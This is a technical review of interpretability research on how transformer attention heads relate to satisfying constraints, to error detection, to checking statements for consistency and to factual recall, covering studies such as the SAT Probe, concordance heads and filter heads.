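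On ordinary web text, NRGPT had a validation loss of 3.467, compared with 2.921 for a standard GPT of the same width. A GPT that reuses one layer at every step but has no energy scored 3.454, a difference from NRGPT smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of the gap between NRGPT and the standard GPT therefore seems to come from using the same weights at every step, although the standard GPT also had more parameters (124 million, against 90 million for NRGPT). Dehmamy and colleagues add that the models that strictly descend their energy do not necessarily perform best.

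Xu and colleagues kept separate weights for each layer and tied them only within a layer, so that each head takes a true gradient step. In models of around a hundred million parameters, tying the weights this way halved the attention parameters and had only a small effect on prediction. The tie between matching and writing therefore harms prediction less than the Aunt Sally example might suggest. They also had to replace rotary position embeddings, which Llama models use, because these make the matrices depend on the positions of both tokens.

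Their design lets us test whether more settling helps. Taking two gradient steps per layer instead of one consistently improved the models, and the two-step attention could beat the standard version with fewer parameters. Running the same layer twice gave little or no benefit. Three or more steps brought no consistent gain over two. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training through repeated steps, and point to a synthetic problem on which up to eight steps helped. The language results show that a second step is useful, but they do not show that models benefit from settling completely.

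Ren and colleagues reasoned that if attention is gradient descent, better optimisation methods should give better attention. They borrowed Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the previous step and evaluates the gradient ahead of the current position. A 160-million-parameter model with this change needed 15.7% fewer training tokens to match standard attention. However, the new layer keeps its ordinary value matrix and treats the head's output as a gradient, whether or not it is one. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the head descending any energy, and may come from the extra connections between layers.

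The network in *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026), which is not a transformer, does settle on a state that satisfies hard constraints. Each constraint has its own multiplier, a variable that grows while the state violates the constraint and pushes the state back toward satisfying it. The network runs until nothing changes. After training on 1,000 solved puzzles, it solved all 422,786 puzzles in a difficult Sudoku test set, and one example took 952 passes through the grid. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, so within a single pass it can't keep running until its state stops changing.

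### What ordinary models do with a constraint

To test this account directly on an ordinary language model, researchers could first measure how close W_OV is to a multiple of W_QK in each head. They could then calculate the corresponding energy and check whether it falls from layer to layer on real text, using heads with shuffled output matrices as a baseline. If the energy fell no faster in the trained model than in the baseline, the account would describe a family of possible heads but explain little about the ones that training produces.

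The behaviour of existing models gives a reason to doubt the strong version of the claim. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 14 models on prompts in which an obvious surface cue competes with an unstated condition on what is feasible, and the models often failed. Probes on two open-weight models could decode the condition from the internal states, but it only sometimes affected the decision. Patching could repair the failure.

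A settling network could make the same mistake if it gave the cue too much weight, because other constraints can outweigh a soft one. But the patching result suggests that the mistake arises at least partly because the condition doesn't reach the part of the computation that determines the completion. If the condition never gets there, it can't affect the completion, which then doesn't reflect the best fit to everything the model has encoded.

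## Does attention to the constraints in a prompt predict a correct answer?

The settling account is hard to test because it requires an energy function that ordinary models may not have. A weaker claim, which requires no such function, is that a model is more likely to meet the conditions in a prompt when it attends more to the words that state them. Researchers can test this claim with attention weights and an answer key.

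### Questions as sets of constraints

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, treat a factual question as a set of pairs:

{(C₁, V₁), …, (C_K, V_K)}

Each Cₖ is a stretch of the prompt that names a constraint. Each Vₖ is a verifier that returns 1 if the answer meets that constraint and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is correct only if every verifier returns 1. If a prompt asks for a book written by Ernest Hemingway and published between 1923 and 1939, *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) meets the first constraint but not the second.

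If the prompt asks when a basketball player was born, the player's name is the only constraint. "Constraint" therefore means less here than it did for Rumelhart, since there are no other constraints to weigh the name against. The verifiers, such as a comparison with a database, are also outside the model, so the definition doesn't imply that the model checks anything itself.

The definition helps describe how hard a question is. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked Llama-2 models for words with a given first and last letter, and the models did worse when fewer English words fitted. The models also did better on questions about basketball players whose Wikidata pages had more links, a rough measure of how often the training text mentioned those players.

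### The SAT Probe

To predict whether an answer will meet a constraint, the SAT Probe takes the attention weight from the last position of the prompt to the constraint, in every head of every layer. If the constraint has several tokens, it uses the largest weight. (In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", most of the attention goes to "Oubre".) The probe is a logistic regression on these weights:

P(Vₖ = 1) = σ(w · Aₖ + b)

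Here Aₖ is the list of attention weights, σ is the sigmoid, and w and b are learned from answers already marked right or wrong. In Llama-2 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, the list has 5,120 entries. When a prompt has several constraints, the probe multiplies its predicted probabilities for them. For example, probabilities of 0.9 for the author and 0.4 for the date give 0.36 for the whole answer.

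Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the probe on 10 datasets with over 40,000 prompts, using Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared it with the model's confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The table gives their results for the largest model as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

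| Question | SAT Probe | Confidence | Both together | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Film's director | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Song's performer | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | – |
| Person's citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 | – |
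| Headquarters location | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 | – |
| Book by author and date | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 | – |
| Nobel winner by birthplace | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | – |
| Word by first and last letter | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |

Across the three model sizes, confidence predicted correctness better than the probe in 14 of 21 comparisons on questions with one constraint. The probe did better in six, all on mother tongue and citizenship, and one was a tie. On questions with two constraints, the probe did better in six of nine comparisons. Combining confidence and the probe usually worked best because they made different mistakes. For example, some wrong answers had high confidence but almost no attention to the constraint.

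The probe can also identify which constraint failed, whereas confidence is one number for the whole answer. Llama-2 70B got the first letter of a word right 85% of the time but the last letter only 32%, and the probe predicted these outcomes with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.75. In the two smaller models, attention from the first half of the layers predicted failures about as well as attention from all layers. Stopping at the halfway point would save about half the running time on questions the model would get wrong.

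Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that they labeled the constraint tokens for the probe, and a user's prompt wouldn't have those labels. They also found that the model sometimes answered incorrectly even when it attended to the constraint.

For birth years, the model's accuracy rose with the summed lengths of the vectors that attention moved from the player's name to the last position. This supports the claim that more attention is better, which the probe's accuracy doesn't show by itself because the entries of w can be negative. The measure includes the value vectors, so large attention weights that carry almost nothing add little to the total.

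Even so, the probe predicts only whether an answer will be right. If two players' names draw the same attention, the probe can't predict which years the model will give. It therefore explains much less about completions than the induction circuit, which predicts a particular token.

### Popularity as a common cause

Famous players usually appear more often in a model's training data, so the model is more likely to have learned their birth years. If famous names also receive more attention, attention and accuracy will rise together even if neither affects the other. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that attention weights predicted players' popularity for new names, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models.

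For football teams, popularity alone predicted correct answers almost as well as the probe did in the largest model (0.76 against 0.77). The probe did clearly better for players, films and songs. That gap is weak evidence against popularity as the cause, because the number of links on a Wikidata page only roughly measures how often a name appears in training text, and attention may track that frequency more closely than the links do.

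The questions about letters look like a better test in one respect, because no letter is obscure, and the probe still reached 0.77 on them. But the probe could have learned to recognise hard letters from the attention they receive. Few English words end in "j", for example, which makes it harder than most letters. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the pairs of letters in the test set out of the training set, but the individual letters appeared in both.

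A single probe trained on all seven kinds of one-constraint question did somewhat worse. In the largest model, its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 for songs and from 0.77 to 0.71 for football teams, which is below popularity alone. It was tested on new questions of the same seven kinds, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work on other kinds of question.

### Attention after a forced answer

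*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question. In one question, someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk. Forced-completion probing, the paper's method, appends "drive" in one run and "walk" in another, and uses a third run with no answer as a baseline. Marín wrote 300 such questions about finance, medicine and transport and marked the keywords that determine the right answer, such as "wash" and "car".

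In six models, the position of the appended answer gave the keywords an average of 60% to 65% of its attention in correct runs and 42% to 46% in incorrect ones. A seventh model showed no significant difference, possibly because its tokenizer split some answers into pieces.

This is only weak support for the SAT Probe, which uses attention from before the model answers. Marín measures attention from an answer that he supplied, so the incorrect runs aren't the model's own mistakes. The query at that position also depends on the answer. "Drive" may attend to "car" more than "walk" does just because "drive" and "car" are related. The result shows that the answer affects attention, but it is little evidence of whether attention affects the answer.

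In a published example about a retired investor, the keywords include "default" and "risk", which appear in the written-out correct answer but not in the question. This is puzzling because Marín says that the keywords are aligned with the question and that the runs contain only one token of the answer. If the written-out answers had been in the text, correct runs would have had more keywords for the model to attend to.

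The internal states in the two runs moved about equally far from the baseline, but in increasingly different directions up to the middle layers. In later layers, the state in the incorrect run favoured the wrong token over the right one by about 11.5 to 1 in three of the models. Marín notes that this could mean the model either rejects the wrong answer or accepts it. Appending an unrelated token as a control would help distinguish these two readings, but he has not done this yet. Without that control, even the diverging directions may show only that different tokens produce different states.

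Marín also used patching to look for a layer that causes the difference. He replaced the state entering one layer of the incorrect run with the state from the correct run and measured how much of the correct token's logit this restored. In Llama-2 13B the average recovery was about zero at every depth, and in Mistral 7B it was small and erratic. In a third model, recovery was complete at every layer, including the first. Marín attributed this to a software fault and excluded the model, reasoning that a patch at the first layer can't supply the answer.

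In this design, however, replacing the whole state at the last position should reproduce the correct run exactly, whichever layer is patched. The two runs differ only in their last token, so the causal mask guarantees that every earlier position has the same state in both, and replacing the state there should change nothing. At every layer, a working patch would therefore give a recovery of one at the last position and zero at any other, and neither result could locate a cause. Failing to find a cause this way is not evidence that the processing is spread over many layers.

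### Signals elsewhere in the text

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) links errors to another attention pattern, how much each generated token attends to the token just before it. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The model wrongly included a falcon in its answer, and one head's attention to the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon". On a set of such questions, correct and incorrect answers differed most in attention to the immediately preceding token, less in attention to the one before that, and hardly at all further back.

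Their detector picks the head in each layer that attends most to preceding tokens, then computes a confidence score for each token of the answer:

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is the head's attention to the previous token, and α sets the balance between them. Low attention lowers the score. The first token has no earlier answer token to attend to, so its score is just its probability. The method therefore does not use attention for one-token answers, whereas the SAT Probe uses only attention that the model computes before the answer begins.

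Vazhentsev and colleagues also modified an older detector that averages attention over the prompt and the answer. Leaving out the prompt raised its score from 0.069 to 0.101 on a measure of how well it ranks answers by quality, and choosing the right heads raised it to 0.144. Their full method, which adds token probabilities and carries confidence forward, scored 0.413. Attention to the prompt seems to have diluted the signal in the older detector. But that detector didn't separate constraint tokens from the rest of the prompt, so the result isn't direct evidence against the SAT Probe.

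Another detector, Lookback Lens, compares a token's average attention to the prompt with its average attention to the text generated so far. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) tested it on errors that models made even though the prompt contained the right facts. It did about as well as a probe on internal states, with AUROCs of 0.72 on question answering and 0.74 on summaries, while token probabilities were close to chance. Training it on one task and testing it on the other lowered the scores to 0.62 and 0.69, so part of what it learned was specific to the task.

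Frasca and colleagues then trained a neural network on the whole pattern of attention between tokens. It did better than the simpler methods on both tasks, and reached 0.80 on questions about films. On tests of gender bias and arithmetic, it did best when it also used the language model's internal states. So the best way to detect errors from attention depends on the kind of error, which is hard to reconcile with one general rule about constraints.

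### Failed runs that attend more

In instruction following, the correlation can be reversed. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that a model had already solved and added features of its successful answer, such as the length or the method, to the prompt as instructions. The model's earlier answer already met these instructions, but the model now failed some of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the tasks it had solved before, on average, and the other models solved a smaller share of theirs.

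For mathematics problems, they measured how much seven models attended to the added instructions. At each step and in each head, they took the smallest set of tokens that together received half the attention. The score is the instructions' share of this set divided by their share of the whole text. If the instructions make up 20% of the set and 10% of the text, the score is 2. Averaged over the heads in the last four layers, the score was higher in failed runs than in successful ones, and the gap grew towards the end of the answer.

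"Failed" here means that the model got the mathematics wrong, not that it broke an instruction. In a related test with required keywords, models met over 94% of the requirements but kept only 84% of their successes. This is compatible with the results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues because the two studies use "constraint" for different things. In their study, a constraint such as a player's name identifies the fact that the model needs. An instruction about length doesn't help the model solve an equation.

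Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the instructions interferes with the reasoning. The causation could also run the other way, with the model attending more to the instructions after its reasoning has gone wrong. The gap was largest near the end, when an error may already have happened, which fits this second explanation. They didn't change the attention to test which explanation is right.

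### Changing the attention

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to explaining why popularity, attention and accuracy go together. It uses sparse autoencoders to find some features in Gemma 2 that respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to names it can't. For example, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

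Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question in a set about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature also reduced the attention of heads that normally move facts from the name to the end of the prompt.

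So recognition can control attention. This supports the view that popularity is a common cause of both attention and accuracy. But popularity could affect accuracy partly through attention, because the heads whose attention drops are the ones that supply the fact.

Blocking attention tests that second step. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) stopped models from attending to the subject of a question and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as "associated" if blocking attention changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer. One such error is that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears with his name in the training text.

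In Llama 3 8B, 16% of wrong answers were of this kind, and the figure was about 29% among the most popular subjects. The errors that depend most on the subject are therefore most common where the correlation between popularity and accuracy would lead us to trust the model. In a separate check, corrupting the model's internal states also affected these errors about as much as it affected correct answers. Existing detectors distinguished these errors from correct answers with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors.

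These experiments show that attention to the subject often affects the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. An error detector based on attention to the subject should therefore miss many associated errors.

Other researchers increase attention instead of blocking it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that multiplying a token's attention weight by m before rescaling is the same as adding log m to its score. If an instruction has 20% of a head's attention and m is 4, its share rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8), or 50%. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three such methods. PASTA reduces attention to everything except the instruction in selected heads, SpotLight guarantees the instruction a minimum share in all heads, and InstABoost adds a fixed amount to the instruction's scores.

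These methods can make models follow instructions better, which is the most direct evidence that attention to a constraint helps the model satisfy it. They also have drawbacks, as the results of Qi and colleagues would suggest. A token's influence depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, so extra attention can only amplify what that vector already carries.

That limit matters more for facts than for instructions. An instruction to answer in French is in the prompt, so the model can get the information it needs by attending to it. A player's name doesn't contain a birth year, and if the model never learned the year, more attention to the name can't supply it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues left experiments that change attention to constraints for future work. In the question about Obama's birthplace, more attention to his name might well raise the logits of both Honolulu and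 Chicago.

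## Do some attention heads check statements for consistency?

Researchers have found a few heads that attend only when two parts of the text fit together, or only when they clash. This comes closer to testing an answer than attending to the right words does, because a model can attend closely to "Barack Obama" and still give the wrong birthplace.

### A yellow banana and a red one

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They expected the model to recall that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

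What they found was two sets of heads that can attend from the colour back to "banana". Concordance heads attend there when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend there when it doesn't. QK attribution traced the difference to colour features in the query and banana features in the key:

| Stated colour | Effect on concordance heads' score at "banana" | Effect on discordance heads' score at "banana" |
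|---|---|---|
| Yellow | raises it | lowers it |
| Red | lowers it | raises it |

A similar pattern shows up in the weights, without any dictionary of features. If a direction f is an eigenvector of a head's W_QK with eigenvalue λ, then two positions that both contain f add this to the score:

fᵀ W_QK f = λ‖f‖²

Positive eigenvalues therefore increase attention to positions that resemble the current one, and negative eigenvalues reduce it. The eigenvalues tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads.

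The researchers then weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the yellow prompt, changing only the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed to "No". In further experiments, scaling the output of a single head was enough to change the answer.

Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger push than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, while one failure is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone. This explanation is plausible, but the two pushes went through different heads, and the concordance heads may have needed more scaling because they normally write shorter vectors.

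### What the heads write

The word "banana" comes before the colour, so the causal mask makes its vector identical in both prompts. The OV circuit works from that vector alone, so the colour can change only how much these heads write from "banana". Any sign of whether the colour fits must therefore be in which heads attend to "banana" and how strongly.

This explains why the answers differed, which the attribution graphs did not show. The graphs traced both answers back to features at "banana". In the yellow prompt, those features fed into a feature for plausible properties of things, which fed into a "correct answer" feature. In the red prompt, they fed into a "discordant statements" feature, which fed into one for false statements about equalities. Many of the features at "banana" were generic, such as one for nouns after descriptors.

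Kamath and colleagues do not know which of these features the OV circuits use. The circuits may depend on something specific to bananas, or almost any noun might work, in which case the heads act as switches. Researchers could test this by holding the attention weights fixed and replacing the value at "banana" with the value from another noun. If the answer stayed the same, the QK circuit would be doing all the checking.

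The knowledge that bananas are yellow is either in W_QK, which links "banana" to "yellow" directly, or in earlier layers, which have already added the colour to the vector at "banana". In the second case, the model recalls the colour before checking it, so the mechanism is closer to what the researchers expected than it first appears.

### A gap of five

The same heads appear to check sums. Claude answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". The concordance head attended more from "23" to the second number when it was 5, and the discordance head did so when it was 6. The query at "23" contained features for numbers separated by an interval of 5, which interacted with the features for "5" or "6" in the key.

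Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that the model had first computed the sum. The model seems to detect that 18 and 23 differ by 5 and then check whether the second number is 5. This is still arithmetic, since finding the difference amounts to subtracting 18 from 23. The evidence is weaker than for the banana example because it consists of attention patterns and QK attributions, without a steering experiment.

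### Comparing two copies of a number

Earlier in the same year, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, reported heads in small open models that check something simpler. They wrote short solutions to word problems and asked the models whether the reasoning was valid. A solution might calculate that Jane has 5 + 8 = 13 apples, then give 13 as the final answer. They put an error in the sum or the final answer, or the same error in both. A model passed only if it rejected the flawed solution and accepted the matching correct one. Random guessing would score 25%, and always answering "valid" would score zero.

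| Model | Error in the sum | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The results in the last column follow from what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which attend from the final answer to the sum when their digits match. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, one such head linked the second digits when both numbers were 13, but not when one was 13 and the other 16. When both were wrongly 16, it linked them as it did in a correct solution. Other heads attended to numbers that didn't match. The researchers reasoned that models relying on consistency heads would struggle with an error that appeared in both places, and all four models did.

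They also replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads per model with patterns from a prompt that had an error only in the sum. All four models then caught many more of the double errors. However, the researchers multiplied the new patterns by more than three, so the experiment shows the effect of an exaggerated signal.

All four models got the sum right every time they had to complete the equation themselves. But probes could read the result reliably only from the later layers, and the circuit for detecting errors was mostly in the middle layers, so the right number seems to become available too late for the check. Adding the state from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back in at layer 1 raised its accuracy on double errors by around 81 percentage points. The gain was smaller in Llama. Timing doesn't explain all the differences between models. Probes had some success in the middle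 layers of both Phi-3-Mini, which caught the most double errors, and Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest.

Kamath and colleagues cite these results as support for their own, but the heads perform different tests. The heads in Claude relate 23 to the number added. A head that compares 16 with 16 is closer to the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2's circuit for choosing between names, and it would work equally well on numbers unrelated to a sum.

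### The odd one out

Luger and colleagues found another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to a mismatch. In a list of countries described as European, it attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only one outside Europe. They then tested the head on 185 generated sentences, each of which said that five cities were in one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

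They call the mechanism same-set suppression. After subtracting the averages, they compared the directions of the head's queries for countries and its keys for cities. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign of the similarity.

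The head therefore finds the foreign city by elimination. It lowers the scores of the country's own cities, and softmax gives the weight they lose to whatever remains.

In ordinary text the pattern was much less consistent. Some examples that activated the head had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region. In one of these, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had moved Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected under suppression. But the median weight was only 0.27 when 51 other African countries were substituted, so a mismatch alone doesn't explain the original 0.87.

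Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what this head does with places. Their evidence also concerns where the head attends, and doesn't show that the head's output affects any completion.

### Checking an answer and producing one

All these heads compare things already in the text. To complete "The color of a banana is", a model has to favour "yellow" before that word appears, so a concordance head has no query at "yellow". An early layer might add a tentative "yellow" to the last position for later heads to check, but the banana experiment didn't test this.

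Models' behaviour also suggests that checking answers and producing them are partly separate. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, which may only mean that yes-or-no questions are easier. When the researchers changed the facts and retrained the models, the models produced the new answers but often accepted the old ones as correct too. The easiness of yes-or-no questions doesn't explain this as well, since a model that checked an answer by producing its own and comparing the two would have rejected the old one.

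Picking an answer from a list comes closer to producing one. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of items and asked it for one of a given type, such as the fruit. Some attention heads, which they call filter heads, encode the condition "is this a fruit?" in their queries and attend to the item whose key meets it. When the researchers moved these queries into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list, the model favoured the fruit in that list 86% of the time. On questions the model had answered correctly, removing 79 filter heads cut accuracy to 22.5%, while removing 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. A QK test of fit can therefore determine the completion, at least when the candidates are in the prompt.

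Sharma and colleagues got a different result when they asked the model whether a list contained any item of a given kind. Accuracy stayed at 98.6% after they removed the 21 heads that their search had picked out for that task. Choosing an item and checking whether one exists seem to depend on different parts of the model.

If the question comes before the list, the model can check whether each item fits the question as it reads and store the result at that item as a "match" flag. When this flag was transplanted to an item that fitted neither question in the experiment, the model chose that item. Here an early check does determine a later choice, much as the answer-selection head copies from the option that already has a "correct answer" feature.

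Checking earlier statements can also change what a model writes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that training could reward this because false statements tend to occur together. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance, so a model that detects one falsehood can better predict the next.

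They built a one-layer transformer whose attention does this by subtracting the fact stated in the text from the fact it recalls about the subject. The two cancel if they match and leave a remainder if they don't. Suppose the remainder has length 2 and the prediction for the next fact, at right angles to it, has length 1. Rescaling the whole vector to length 1 shrinks the prediction to about 0.45, whereas with no remainder it stays at 1. The model therefore predicts the next fact less confidently after a false statement. The banana experiment did not clearly find this kind of recall and comparison in Claude.

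In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely when two false sentences preceded the prompt than when two true ones did. Steering the model along the direction that separates true from false statements made the correct answer more likely again. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't trace this effect to particular heads. The effect also shows that a consistent completion can be false, because after two false sentences, a third may fit the text best.

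The most direct evidence that checking heads affect what a model writes next comes from a model that writes out its attempts. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to reach a target number by combining other numbers. After each attempt, the model writes whether it worked. Disabling 3 of its 576 heads, chosen from those that attend to the target, made it reject nearly all its correct solutions and keep searching. In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, a similar effect required disabling 351 heads, and the model usually identified its mistake soon afterward. Both models had the target in the prompt, so these heads only had to compare two numbers, whereas the banana question depends on knowledge from training.

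### A few heads in a few models

The evidence for concordance and discordance heads comes from one model, mainly from one question about a banana and one sum. Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to find out which kinds of properties these heads can check. The evidence for consistency heads comes from four models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, all tested on adding two single-digit numbers.

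Other judgements may depend less on attention heads. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for components that five open models use both when they rate a text from 1 to 5 and when they classify it. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Across three of the tasks, the shared components were two to nine MLP layers and at most three attention heads, and three of the models had no shared heads. Attention must still have combined information from the two sentences, but much of the judging may happen afterwards.

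## How do several sources of information combine into one completion?

To explain a completion, researchers have to trace the computation from the prompt to the final logits and work out what the attention and MLP layers each add. They have done this for facts, paired items in a list, and rhymes. In all three cases, the completion depends on information from at least two places.

### From a subject to a fact about it

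To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine a subject (Beats Music) with a relation (ownership). Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using about 1,200 prompts per model that it completed correctly. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen words for several layers at a time, then measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. The relation words mattered in earlier layers than the subject did.

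Meanwhile, facts about the subject accumulated at its last token. When the researchers converted GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" directly into logits, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens at this position were associated with the subject. Removing the output of early MLP layers there cut that share by about 88%, whereas removing the output of attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

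Attention then brought the answer to the last position. On 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 wrote a vector whose top token was the model's answer. MLP layers did this on 31.3%. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads did more than copy the top-ranked token. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position uses the relation as a query to extract the right fact from the subject.

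In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B. Because logits and head outputs are both essentially sums, the researchers could calculate how much each head raised each candidate's logit, and how much of that increase came from the subject or the relation. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution.

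| Component | Attends mainly to | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Colosseum" | facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome |
| Relation heads | "country of" | many countries, such as Italy and Spain |
| Mixed heads | both | both groups, and Italy in particular |
| MLP layers at the last position | – | many countries |

Subject heads raise the scores of much the same facts about a subject whatever the question is. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads respond to what is being asked, so here they raise the scores of much the same countries for any subject. The right answer gets the highest score because both groups of heads raise it.

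These "misfires" are hard to explain if the last position extracts only the relevant fact. But both accounts can be partly right, because the relation sometimes affects how much subject heads attend to the subject, and mixed heads favour the right answer by themselves. The evidence for the additive account also comes from a small set of handwritten prompts.

Chughtai and colleagues point out that circuit studies can easily miss half of such a sum. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", and anything that raises both equally cancels out of that difference. Their circuit therefore explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it predicts a name at all.

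### Why addition acts like a soft "and"

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, so adding two contributions multiplies their effects:

e^(s + r) = eˢ × eʳ

Here s is the subject's contribution to a token and r is the relation's. The table shows invented contributions for the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of". James comes from Ohio, so the subject raises "Ohio" as well as "basketball".

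| | Basketball | Ohio | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution from the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution from the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability from the subject alone | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Probability from the relation alone | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Probability from the sum | 79% | 11% | 11% |

Neither source alone determines the answer, but together they raise the probability of "basketball" from 47% to 79%. Averaging the two sets of probabilities would have left it at 47%, because a high probability from either source raises a token's average.

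The "and" is soft because neither source can rule out an answer on its own. If the subject raised "Ohio" by 5 instead of 2, the model would give "Ohio" a probability of 71%, even though Ohio is not a sport. The additive account therefore predicts wrong answers that fit either the subject or the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found many tokens of both kinds among the model's top predictions.

A strict "and" also needs a threshold. In their toy example, a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2 and another 1 if it is divisible by 3, while the logit for "false" is always 1.5. For 12, the logit for "true" is 2, so the model answers "true". For 9, it is only 1, so the model answers "false".

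Addition doesn't help when several candidates fit both sources equally well. For example, Honolulu and Chicago may fit equally well when the question is where Barack Obama was born. Choosing between them requires either a component that responds to the subject and the relation together, as a mixed head might, or the kind of query that Geva and colleagues proposed.

### Factual recall in newer models

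The roles of MLP layers and attention vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the subject's last token. The architecture does not require either arrangement. The proofs in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) include one construction in which an MLP selects the requested fact while attention only averages, and another in which attention heads select it without an MLP.

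Recall also takes more than one step. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the fewest layers that had to process a subject before the model could answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's vector and filled the others with vectors from the same prompt with Bill Gates as the subject. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

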